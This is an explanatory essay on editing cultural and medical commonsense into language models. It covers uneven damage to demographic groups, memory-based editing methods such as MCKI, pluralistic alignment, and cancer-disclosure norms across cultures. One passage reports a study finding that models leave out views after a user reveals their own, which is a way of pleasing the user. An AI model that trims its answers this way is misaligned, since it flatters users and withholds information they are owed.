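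This protection is unreliable. The many people in Chennai or Nairobi who use a chatbot in English would get the full effect of an English edit. Spanish speakers in Bogotá and Madrid would get the same partial effect, whatever their own customs. Better multilingual models will probably also carry edits across languages more consistently, which is good when an edit updates a fact, such as who is prime minister, but bad when it concerns a custom that varies between cultures, such as what to give as a wedding present.

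### Uneven damage to different groups

Locality is usually reported as an average, which can hide whom the damage affects. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) breaks locality down by race, region and gender. Its dataset, Seesaw-CF, has 3,516 edits to facts about real people, such as their native language, citizenship or field of work.

One edit changes the native language of the engineer Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. This shouldn't affect other people whose native language is English, such as Barack Obama. To check, the researchers compared how strongly the model preferred the right answer before and after the edit:

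D = [P(English) − P(Dutch)] after − [P(English) − P(Dutch)] before

Suppose the model assigned 0.8 to English and 0.1 to Dutch for Obama before the edit, and 0.6 and 0.2 after it. Then D is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, so the edit has reduced the model's confidence in a fact about someone else. Averaging D over each group shows whether confidence falls more for some groups than for others.

Editing a model can damage its knowledge of some groups more than others, but the pattern depends on the editing method. MEND, which uses a second network to work out the change in weights, made GPT-J less sure of the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. Citizens of North American countries were less affected. Constrained fine-tuning had its worst effects on facts about the language and birthplace of people from North America and Europe. With MEMIT, Mistral's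 instruction-tuned model became less confident in a third of the combinations of racial group and type of fact. Halevy and colleagues emphasise the harm to Asian and African subjects in their summary, but their detailed results support a weaker claim, that the damage is uneven and hard to predict.

Editing one fact about a person also affected other facts about them. In one test, GPT-J could pick the right field of work for 24% of the people. This fell to 7% after MEMIT changed their recorded gender, and to 2% after MEND did. Gender is only weak evidence of whether someone is a physicist, so the edits must have disturbed an association the model had learned.

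Three annotators in the United States compared 252 pairs of longer texts that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia and racism after edits to citizenship. After one edit, GPT-J began a description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow by calling him "a female cat". Most of the edits changed men to women, or Europeans to people from Asia, the Middle East or Africa, so we can't tell from this comparison whether edits in the opposite direction do the same harm.

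None of these edits concerned commonsense, and GPT-J is an old model. The result still matters for editing what a model knows about customs, because customs are tied to nationality and religion at least as closely as a person's field of work is tied to gender. An average locality score of 95% could mean that an edit changed a few answers about every group, or nearly all the answers about one small group.

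### When spreading is a success and when it is damage

Most research on editing considers an edit better if it carries over to more questions. Generality and portability scores are both higher when it does. This is right for universal facts. A model that learns that ice melts in the sun should apply this to frozen puddles too, whether the question is in Tamil or English and whether it is about Kenya or Canada.

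For a local custom, the same reach can be a fault. Suppose an edit teaches a model that wedding guests bring cash in an envelope, as in Japan:

| The edit also changes the answer to | If the target were true everywhere | Since the custom is local |
|---|---|---|
| "What do I take to a wedding in Osaka?" | success | success |
| "What do I take to a wedding in Toronto?" | success | damage |
| "What do I take to a graduation?" | success, if the rule covers all celebrations | probably damage |
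| the Osaka question, asked in Tamil | success | success |
| a Tamil speaker's question about a wedding in Chennai | success | damage |

Even an edit about a custom should spread to some other questions. A guest in Osaka needs the same advice whether they ask in English or Tamil. The edit should apply only to the place or community that the custom belongs to, and neither the wording nor the language of a question reliably identifies that place or community.

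Standard tests can't detect when an edit crosses this limit, because they don't define it. They test generality with rewordings of the edited question and locality with unrelated questions. The questions most at risk fall between these two groups, because they are about the same subject in another place. If a tester counts the Toronto question as a test of generality, an edit that produces the wrong advice for Toronto will raise the score.

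ConKE makes the problem larger because it generalises each item and adds new examples before the edit. This fixes many errors at once if the answer holds for every celebration, but if it holds only for weddings in one country, each new example could displace valid answers about what people do elsewhere. Generalising an edit is safe only if someone has checked that the answer holds across the wider category, which means checking more communities as the category becomes more abstract.

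### An unedited model is not neutral

An unedited model already favours some cultures. Its answers depend on what people have written, in which languages and about which places, and on how its developers trained it afterwards. In Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 did far better on questions about everyday life in the United States than in Iran. Halevy and colleagues suspect that facts about North American citizens survived MEND's edits because the models were trained on more North American text. If developers avoid editing, this imbalance remains, and the people it disadvantages have no reason to regard that choice as neutral.

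An edit can make a valid answer less likely and still improve the model. Suppose the unedited model had given a fork a probability of 0.95, chopsticks 0.03, and hands and a spoon 0.01 each. Raising chopsticks to 0.30 would lower the fork to about 0.69, but the probabilities would better reflect how people around the world eat. Displacement is a problem only when it lowers an answer's probability below what some group of people needs from the model.

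Locality is also a poor guide because it measures whether an edit leaves the model's other answers unchanged, so an edit can score lower for correcting a bias in them. For commonsense, researchers would do better to compare the model's answers, both before and after the edit, with what people in each place say.

But the objection doesn't justify any particular edit. A developer who raises the probability of "chopsticks" from 0.03 to 0.95 has only replaced one dominant answer with another. And the model's earlier unfairness doesn't excuse an edit that makes an existing imbalance worse.

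Researchers don't yet know whether real edits to commonsense usually reduce these imbalances or add to them. The experiments on displacement used siblings, film locations, native languages and capital cities. Their results make it likely that a careless edit to a custom would displace other valid answers, at least with methods that store one answer per subject. But in none of these experiments did researchers edit a custom and then ask the model about it country by country. Until someone runs that test, developers have no good grounds for assuming that an edit is harmless, or that leaving the model alone would be better.

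## Ways to keep different answers for different cultures

The warning behind ConKE depends on the premise that an edit writes one view into a model. The edits described so far do this, but that could be a limitation of the methods rather than of editing itself. Answers compete for probability only within a single prompt, so an editor could in principle make the model complete "In Osaka, wedding guests bring" and "In Toronto, wedding guests bring" differently. It is hard to change the first answer without also changing the second.

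### Editing customs instead of facts

In *CrossCult-KIBench*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2026) edited customs in models and then checked whether the models' answers for other cultures had changed. This is close to the test missing from the experiments on siblings and capital cities.

Their models take pictures as well as text. The benchmark has 49 scenarios, such as standing on an escalator or making a hand sign, on topics from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Each scenario has 200 cases, for a total of 9,800. Each case has a picture, a question in English, Chinese and Arabic, and a separate answer for each language. The answers are meant to hold for the United States, China and the Arab region respectively, and aren't translations of each other.

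One picture shows someone standing in the middle of an escalator. An unedited model's answer in Chinese was that this might bother others, because people usually keep to one side. The benchmark's answer for China is that it is usually fine, because the emphasis is now on standing firmly for safety. A good edit changes the model's Chinese answer to match the benchmark's and leaves its English and Arabic answers unchanged.

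The table shows results for InternVL3.5-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much wording two answers share. The first two columns compare the model's answer with the benchmark's. The last two compare it with the model's answer before the edit, so the unedited model scores 100 in those columns. MCKI is Zeng and colleagues' method, which keeps edits in a separate memory.

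| Method | Edited answer | Same scenario, new picture | Other languages unchanged | Other scenarios unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 91 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| MEND | 19 | 19 | 67 | 43 |
| IKE | 70 | 24 | 25 | 34 |
| MCKI | 80 | 22 | 100 | 90 |

Fine-tuning was the best method for teaching the model the new answer, but it ruined nearly everything else. The drop from 100 to 5 probably reflects general damage to the model rather than Chinese customs replacing American ones. In the examples that Zeng and colleagues print, a fine-tuned model repeats a single Chinese character, or the Arabic word for "security", over and over. They trained one layer for 20 steps at a fairly high learning rate, and gentler training might have preserved much more. They also didn't test ROME or MEMIT, the methods that ConKE relies on most, so we can learn little about those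 from the comparison.

The scores for new pictures are low for every method, partly because two good answers can use different words. Zeng and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the answers' meaning from 0 to 10. With MCKI, the edited answer scored 8.9. Scores for answers about a new picture of the same scenario rose only from 4.0 to 5.7 after the edit, so the model had learned only part of the underlying custom.

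### How the memory works

MCKI never changes the model's weights. It works in four steps:

1. When someone adds a custom, the software stores the picture, the question and the answer, together with a key. To make the key, it runs the picture and question through the model and averages the last layer's hidden states, once over the question and once over the picture. A small trained network, the router, turns the two averages into a single list of numbers, k.
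2. When a user asks something, the software makes a list r from the new picture and question in the same way.
3. It compares r with every stored key and picks the closest. The measure is cosine similarity, (r · k) / (|r| |k|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, the model answers as if the memory were empty. Otherwise, the software places the stored example before the user's question, and the model answers with both in view.

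Like IKE, MCKI puts examples in the prompt, but it also has a gate that controls when to use them. The gate's threshold serves roughly the same purpose as the radius in GRACE.

Zeng and colleagues trained the router to give high similarities to questions that an entry should affect and low ones to questions in other languages or about other scenarios. They then chose the threshold that sorted the most training examples correctly. Suppose four questions that should trigger an entry have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and three that shouldn't have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.6 sorts six of the seven correctly. Lowering it to 0.25 would catch the missed question, but two questions that shouldn't trigger the entry would then do so. This rule counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a developer who thinks giving someone the wrong community's custom is worse than missing the right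 one would need a higher threshold.

In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models to recognise cultural objects in pictures. With GRACE, whose gate was too tight, Qwen3-VL 4B kept 97% of its unrelated answers about pictures but recognised an object in a new picture only 5% of the time. With IKE, which has no gate, it recognised nearly all the new pictures but kept only 32% of the unrelated answers.

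MCKI's score of 100 on other languages means only that no question in another language reached the router's threshold, since any question below it gets exactly the old answer. That isn't hard to achieve, because Chinese is easy to tell from Arabic. The instructions for writing the questions also ruled out any mention of different cultures, so only the language of a question indicates whose custom the user is asking about.

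The main difficulty arises when the language of a question doesn't match the place it's about. An American visiting Shanghai might ask in English whether it's rude to stand in the middle of the escalator. The router should pick the Chinese entry, but it was trained to ignore questions in other languages. The benchmark would even count a change in the English answer as a mistake.

### From three customs to hundreds

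In a second test, Zeng and colleagues inserted the American, Chinese and Arab answers about the same picture, in that order, and then asked for all three. With MCKI, InternVL3.5-8B scored 86 on the inserted answers and 83 on leaving unrelated scenarios unchanged. With fine-tuning instead, it scored 7 and less than 1. The order didn't explain the low scores, since fine-tuned models also lost the Arab answer when it came first.

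On Qwen3.5-9B, MCKI scored 60 on the inserted answers and 74 on unrelated scenarios. MSCKE, which also uses a router, scored slightly higher on the inserted answers, with 62, but only 43 on unrelated scenarios. IKE scored only 14 on the inserted answers, compared with 75 on InternVL3.5-8B.

These results show that the premise is not true of all editing. Software can keep three answers to one question if it stores them separately and can identify which one a user needs. The premise still holds for edits that overwrite a single answer without specifying when the new one applies.

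This memory holds only three answers, though. A useful system would need thousands, many about similar situations, so the closest stored entry would more often be the wrong one.

Nikandrou and colleagues tested longer series of edits on their benchmark, CulturalBind. It has 1,090 concepts from 14 regions, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument from South India. Nearly 40% of the concepts are food and drink. For each model, they selected the concepts it couldn't recognise in a picture and edited the model to name them correctly.

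Single edits worked almost perfectly with most methods, and fine-tuning the last layer reached 100% on all three models. But the models could rarely use the new knowledge to answer related questions. After learning to recognise a nadaswaram, a model might still be unable to say in which region people play "this wind instrument" at weddings, or to describe the instrument without a picture. Portability on these two kinds of question was between 7 and 28%.

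A score of 28% is low, but the models could not have reached 100% because they lacked many of the facts. Even when a question named the concept in plain text, the unedited models correctly answered only 32 to 43% of CulturalBind's encyclopedic questions. Most answers to the portability questions were the same before and after the edit, so attaching a name to a picture did little to damage or improve the model's related knowledge. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the object in too late a layer to look up facts about it.

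Performance fell sharply by 50 successive edits with every method tested. Fine-tuned models lost earlier edits as new ones were made. After a series of edits to the last layer of Qwen3-VL 4B, the model still gave the right name for 54% of the most recent quarter of edits but only 19% of the earliest quarter. WISE, which stores edits in a copy of some of the weights, did badly on both the most recent quarter (25%) and the earliest (30%), which suggests that the edits interfered with each other.

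CulturalBind shows that a developer can't simply repeat a successful cultural edit a few hundred times. A memory that leaves the model's weights unchanged should avoid the forgetting that repeated edits cause, but nobody has tested MCKI at that scale. CulturalBind also doesn't test whether valid answers displace each other, because naming a nadaswaram correctly doesn't replace another culture's valid answer.

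### Three ways to answer one question

Even a model with a perfect memory would have to decide what to say when several stored answers could apply. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to handle disagreement. Suppose someone asks "What should I bring to a wedding?", and in some population 60% of people would bring cash and 40% would bring a boxed present.

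- A steerable model answers for the setting that the user states. If the user mentions Osaka, it says cash.
- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it tells 60 users out of 100 to bring cash and the other 40 to bring a present.

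The last design is a poor way to advise a wedding guest because the answer they get depends on chance. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as simulating a population to try out a survey, and they warn that a model built this way would often repeat a harmful view if many people held it. A guest would learn more from a single reply that mentioned both customs and how common each one is.

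Developers' later training may also work against this design. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers on an international opinion survey with those of real people, measuring the distance between them, which is 0 when they match exactly. Training that made Gemma 7B a better assistant increased this distance from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese respondents and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Americans. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of such losses, finding that on open-ended questions the trained models had largely dropped unhelpful material and gathered the remaining variety into longer replies.

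Presenting several answers suits a user who hasn't said where the wedding is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two measures for such a reply:

coverage = answers that people support and the model gives / all answers that people support

validity = answers that people support and the model gives / all answers the model gives

If people support cash, a boxed present and home-cooked food, and the model suggests cash, a boxed present and a live goat, it has given two of the three supported answers, and two of its own three answers are supported. Both measures are therefore 2/3. Without the second measure, a model could improve its score by listing as many answers as possible.

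In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured coverage with 1,208 people in the United States and 60 questions about values, including politics, religion and family. Participants wrote their own views, voted on each other's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a view as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

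The models covered between 35 and 41% of the views. Even choosing each group's favourite of the eight answers would have covered only 69%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so current models may do better. But the score depends on whether people feel represented, which is harder to achieve than mentioning their view.

Listing more views also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less, and that long answers are harder to read. Models may also leave out views to please the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views after a user revealed their own.

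Some questions shouldn't get several answers. Sorensen and colleagues apply the Overton design only where no answer is conclusively right, and they warn of false balance. A reply about snakebite that gave sleep and antivenom equal space would show false balance.

Tailoring answers to the stated setting seems best for customs, since it gives a guest in Osaka one usable answer. But a model can change its answer when a country is named and still get that country wrong. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four models with 4 to 27 billion weights answer survey questions as people from countries such as Kenya, Germany and India. They measured how much the models' answers differed between countries, as a percentage of how much real people's answers differed.

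When the prompt gave only where the respondent was born and lived, the models exaggerated the differences between countries, producing 184 to 501% of the real amount. When the prompt described each respondent in detail, including personality, beliefs and way of life, the differences fell to between 14 and 59% of the real amount. The software had chosen those details without regard to the country, which may partly explain why the differences were too small. The measure also covers only the size of the differences, not their direction, so a model that swapped Kenya's answers with Germany's could still score 100%.

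Ordinary training may also make models harder to steer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models examples to adapt to, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Models trained to follow instructions were significantly less accurate than the same models before that training in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate in only 7. A different kind of training mostly restored the ability to adapt to examples, and sometimes improved it beyond its earlier level.

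When asked for advice about customs, a model could sensibly answer for the user's setting if they give one, and otherwise ask for it or offer the main alternatives. Combining these approaches seems better than using any one alone, but there is little evidence for this. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and found none meeting their criteria that tested whether a model covers the range of views within particular countries.

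### Language is a poor guide to culture

Users often don't state their setting, and the language of the question, though the most obvious clue, is a bad one. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Their clinical norms, resources and beliefs about health differ.

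Models rely on the language of a question as a clue to the user's culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that asking the same question in another language changes the cultural information a model uses in its answer. The clue could easily be wrong for someone who has moved abroad.

Improving a model's language skills doesn't reliably make its answers fit local values. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared the two and found that they rose together in Google's Gemma models but not in OpenAI's. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) found that adding languages to a training dataset raised its share of cultural material by less and less. Translated maths problems, for instance, add a language but no information about customs.

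Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a language doesn't define a culture and say their method isn't for guessing a user's culture. A developer who used it in a chatbot would still need a way to choose an entry. Guessing from a name or dialect would risk stereotyping, and people don't always want the customs of the place they come from. Asking the user "Where is the wedding?" takes a few seconds and avoids most of these problems.

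### One answer per culture is still one answer

Storing a separate answer for China keeps an American edit from changing that answer, but one answer can't represent everyone in China, because people within a country disagree about a great deal of commonsense. In Wu and Bodhwani's terms, a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm and still miss the disagreement within that country.

Matching the national percentages doesn't guarantee that a model represents each group either. Wu and Bodhwani show this with an example that can be adapted to weddings. Suppose a country has equal numbers of older and younger people, and 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger people bring cash to weddings. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts that half of all people bring cash, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

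Developers could store a separate answer for each group, but the more narrowly they define the groups, the more data they need. A survey of 1,000 people has plenty of women and plenty of people over 60, but perhaps only a handful of women over 60 from one religious minority. If a model gives that group its own answer based on so few responses, the answer may reflect a difference that doesn't exist.

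For CrossCult-KIBench, Zeng and colleagues searched public sources rather than surveying people. They wrote a description of each scenario, including what people in each setting would be expected to think. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then drafted the questions and answers, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the edited models against those answers. Zeng and colleagues describe human checks of the descriptions and pictures, but no check of the finished answers by people from the three settings. CulturalBind has a similar weakness. GPT-5.2 wrote its questions from English Wikipedia, and the researchers checked 200 of more than 10,000. About 90% of those 200 were clear and 95% had answers that Wikipedia supported.

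This matters more for an opinion than for the name of an instrument. One question in CrossCult-KIBench, written in Chinese, is whether the setup in a picture makes passers-by feel safer or watched. The unedited model's output was "under surveillance". The benchmark's answer is that most people consider the setup a necessary way to maintain public safety and order and usually feel reassured. MCKI inserted this answer successfully and got full marks from the judge.

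Perhaps most people in China would agree with that answer, but others surely feel watched. The edit replaced the reply that reflected their view with one that a language model had drafted. A better router would not have prevented this, because the edit affected exactly the questions it was meant to affect.

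## Edited commonsense in healthcare

A bad edit about medicine can do more damage than one about wedding customs, because it can affect which drug a doctor prescribes or whether a patient learns that she has cancer. Zhang and colleagues name healthcare as a sensitive use, but they didn't test ConKE on medical questions. The risk to patients from favouring one view depends first on what the edit is about.

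Some medical facts hold everywhere. Twice the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) can damage the liver, and aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children who have had flu or chickenpox. Correcting a model on either point deprives no one of a valid answer. Other medical facts depend on place, and some of what passes for medical commonsense is a norm, such as who a doctor should tell about a diagnosis.

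### Good advice in one country can be wrong in another

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why medical advice has to differ between places. Some communities vaccinate children against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, earlier or later than others because clinics are hard to reach. African cancer patients often see a doctor much later than Western patients do, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit. Treatment also depends on which drugs and equipment a clinic has.

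They collected 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors across 16 countries and tested 30 models. The best, GPT-4o, got 79% of the experts' multiple-choice questions right, about nine points less than on questions in the style of the US licensing exam. This gap doesn't necessarily show a Western slant, because one set of questions may be harder. The models also did better on questions that mention an African place, perhaps because trainees wrote most of these. Scores have since risen, and *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists results of up to 86%.

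A fairer comparison uses the same illness in two places. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, has a US edition and an international one. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used language models to find where the editions disagree, for instance on which drug to try first. They turned the disagreements into 731 pairs of patient cases. Seven of Google's Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on average on the US versions. In international cases, the models might use British terms, such as 999 for an ambulance, but still apply American criteria for diagnosis or treatment, a mistake that someone checking only whether the answer sounded local would miss.

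The researchers then put a guideline in the prompt, which is close to editing a model through its prompt. The right edition raised the international scores by 18.9 points and halved the gap between regions. With the wrong edition, the models scored lower than they had with no guideline, in both US and international cases. This is the closest there is to a direct test of whether favouring one country's view makes medical advice worse elsewhere, and the advice did get worse. The test is limited because Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the answers. The international edition also draws mostly on American, British, European and Oceanian guidelines, so we can learn little from the results about places such as Lagos or Lima.

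Models also have different gaps before they are edited. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could name the guideline behind their advice. GPT-5 did better than the DeepSeek and Qwen models on guidelines from most regions, but not on those from mainland China. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) found large differences in performance across 20 languages, with the worst results in languages that have little digital text. An edit that a hospital in Shanghai needs for one model may be unnecessary for another.

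### Whom the doctor tells

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it completes "When a test shows cancer, the doctor first tells" with "the patient". Older people in Los Angeles disagreed in the 1990s about whether doctors should tell the patient first, although many Americans would find this completion too obvious to need an edit.

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, recruited at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County. Each interviewer shared the ethnic background of the person they interviewed, and all the Korean and Mexican Americans chose to speak their native language. The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide about life support.

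| | African American | European American | Mexican American | Korean American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 88% | 87% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 63% | 69% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 60% | 65% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. The groups disagreed about whether the patient should know too. Ethnicity predicted people's answers better than education, income, age or religion did.

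People within each group also disagreed. Among Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers, 83% wanted the doctor to tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 52% of those aged 80 or under wanted this, but only 25% of those over 80.

These numbers come from volunteers in one city, and they are three decades old. The question was also about an imaginary patient, so we don't know what people would have wanted for themselves. Berkman and Ko (2009) later interviewed a small group of older Korean immigrants in New York. Most of them (23 people) thought doctors should tell patients they have cancer. These 23 tended to be younger and to have lived in the United States longer than those who disagreed. An edit based on the Los Angeles majority would have given most of this group the wrong answer.

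Doctors' habits have changed even faster. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97% made a point of telling them. Doctors in Japan routinely withheld such diagnoses until the 1980s, according to *Cultural context in medical ethics*. A plausibility verifier trained on what American doctors did in 1961 would probably have marked "the doctor tells the patient" as an error.

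### Patients and their relatives want different things

Even within one country, views on whether to tell patients they have cancer depend on who is asked. *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis from China in which about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, but half of the relatives (plausible range 33 to 67%) chose to hide it. It also cites a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, where 70.5% favoured telling the patient directly but 72.1% left the decision to the family.

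So a developer looking for the Chinese answer could find "the doctor tells the family first" by recording what usually happens, or "the doctor tells the patient" by asking patients. Commonsense databases mostly record what usually happens, so they would tend to contain the first answer.

Doctors in other countries also don't always do what they believe they should. *Palliative care in Mozambique* reports that 99.5% of the physicians surveyed thought it was the doctor's job to give patients their diagnosis, but 60.1% preferred to tell the family first. Doctors can also misjudge what their patients want. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, only 0.3% of patients would have left a cancer diagnosis to their family, but 13.6% of physicians thought their patients preferred this.

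People may also want to know their diagnosis without wanting to know how long they have left. In a Saudi study, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, 90.5% of participants favoured telling patients plainly that they have cancer, but only 36.3% of patients and 6.7% of clinicians supported telling them about a poor prognosis. An edit such as "the doctor tells the patient everything" would not distinguish between the two.

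### Who gains and who loses from each edit

A developer could choose at least three edit targets:

| Edit target | Helps | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor tells the patient first | patients who want to know, even if their relatives object | patients who would rather leave bad news to their family |
| The doctor tells the family first | patients who want their family to handle it | patients who want to know, or who don't trust their family |
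| The doctor asks the patient how much they want to know and who else should hear | most patients who can say what they want | patients too ill to answer, or who guess the news from the question |

Storing a separate answer for each culture wouldn't solve the problem, because the Korean Americans in Los Angeles split almost evenly on whether the doctor should tell the patient.

CancerNetwork describes a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asks the oncologist not to tell her how serious it is, because in their culture her husband and his rabbi decide what she should know. When her family is out of the room, she repeatedly tells a junior doctor that she wants to be told. A model with a stored answer for her community would recommend following her husband's wishes. A model edited to put the patient first would correctly recommend telling her,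 but it would also recommend telling a woman who wanted her husband to deal with it.

Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to hear the news and make the decisions themselves or leave both to their family. They argue that this still respects patients' autonomy, since a patient can choose to let others decide. Forcing the truth on someone who doesn't want it could be another way for doctors to impose their own view of what is best for the patient.

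A patient who is asked "How much would you like to know?" just after a biopsy can guess the result. Doctors can reduce this problem by asking before the test, when the question is still routine. Telling a patient too much is also harder to correct than telling too little, because a doctor can share the news later but can't take it back. But waiting has risks too. One relative told Hu and colleagues that their father died ten months after his diagnosis, and that the family never dared to tell him what the doctor had said.

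It also matters who uses the model. A doctor can overrule bad advice about disclosure, but a patient may not know that anything is missing. Families in Hu and colleagues' interviews told patients that a tumour was "just a lump" and described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. One father searched online and began to suspect cancer. Today he might ask a chatbot. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) cites a survey showing that, by 2024, roughly 17% of adults asked chatbots about their health at least monthly.

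If that father asks what his drug is for, an honest answer may reveal what his family has been hiding from him. The chatbot should still tell him, because by asking he has shown that he wants to know. If a family-first edit made the chatbot evasive, a custom about what doctors volunteer would become a reason to mislead a patient who asks. A patient-first edit could fail his daughter if she asks how to prepare him for the news and the chatbot only tells her that it's the doctor's job.

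### When an edit should override a local belief

Sometimes an edit should contradict what a community believes. Cancerworld's *Cancer is universal, meaning is not* reports that many people think cancer is contagious or a punishment for past deeds. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes language models that repeat scepticism about vaccines or promote alternative cancer treatments, often with scientific-sounding explanations. Leaving such a model unedited is more dangerous than correcting it, because a patient whose beliefs it confirms could give up effective treatment for a useless one.

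An edit saying that cancer isn't contagious still needs careful wording. Cancer itself doesn't normally spread between people, but HPV, which can cause cancer, does. If the edit also changed the model's answers about HPV, it could weaken the case for vaccination.

Some cultural norms do not deserve protection. *Cultural context in medical ethics* argues that withholding a diagnosis may have been ethical in its Japanese context, but harmful experiments on people without their consent are wrong in any culture.

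Hiding a diagnosis is a harder case because the custom rests partly on a factual belief, namely that the truth destroys patients' hope and makes them sicker. If this were true everywhere, it would strengthen the case for a family-first edit everywhere. The evidence is mixed:

- *Quality of life of cancer patients at palliative care units* describes three studies in which patients who didn't know their diagnosis had better quality of life or functioned better. A South Korean study found the opposite.
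- *I want to live, but …* cites a study from South India that found no difference in anxiety or depression between patients who knew and patients who didn't.
- *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor* found that Chinese breast cancer patients who knew their diagnosis survived longer, but it lacked data on their income, education and psychological condition.

Hu and colleagues' interviews suggest why such comparisons are hard to trust. Relatives considered how well each patient would cope before deciding whether to tell them. One hid the diagnosis from a mother who already had mild depression, while another told a husband who was a respected teacher and made the family's decisions. If families more often tell the patients who seem strongest, those patients may live longer whether or not knowing helps them. A developer therefore has no good grounds for writing into a model that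 knowing the diagnosis either harms or heals patients. Better evidence wouldn't settle whether families should tell patients, since a patient may want to know even if it makes her sadder.

### What happens when researchers edit medical models

Editing even a plain medical fact is difficult. In Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, the researchers took medical exam questions that a model had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers. They then measured reliability on the same questions, generality on new clinical cases, and locality on unrelated questions that the model had previously answered correctly. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Indian entrance exams, with one edit at a time:

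| Method | Edited questions right | New cases right | Unrelated answers still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 33% | 30% | 62% |
| MEMIT | 28% | 25% | 65% |
| GRACE | 36% | 29% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | 44% | 31% | 87% |

ConKE uses the first three of these methods. With ROME and MEMIT, the model learned at most a third of the corrections and lost more than a third of the unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues got better results by having the model write an explanation of the right answer and then editing that explanation into the model. This raised performance by 6 to 11% on average, depending on the model.

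Repeated edits did far more damage. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on a maths test and a trivia test, and sometimes produced random punctuation. Its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell from 79% to 26%, about what guessing would give. AlphaEdit kept the HellaSwag score at 78.5%, but accuracy on other medical questions dropped by 9.5%, compared with 3.3% on non-medical ones. A general test could therefore miss much of the damage to the model's medical knowledge.

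Updating a model for new guidelines can also make it worse at other clinical work. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, Qwen3 4B, recent cancer treatment recommendations. They tested it on working out how advanced a cancer is and on HealthBench Professional, a set of real chat tasks from clinicians.

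| Update | Cancer staging | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |
| RECIPE, another editing method | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Retrieved guideline text in the prompt | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Best fine-tuning | 64.8% | 0.263 |

A developer who looked only at cancer staging would have approved RECIPE, although the model had become much worse at helping clinicians. The best fine-tuning used questions that each described several patients and gave one list of possible answers for all of them, so the model had to learn which treatment suits which patient. All of these methods might work better on larger models, but *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found that models can recognise that guidance has changed and still mix old advice with new.

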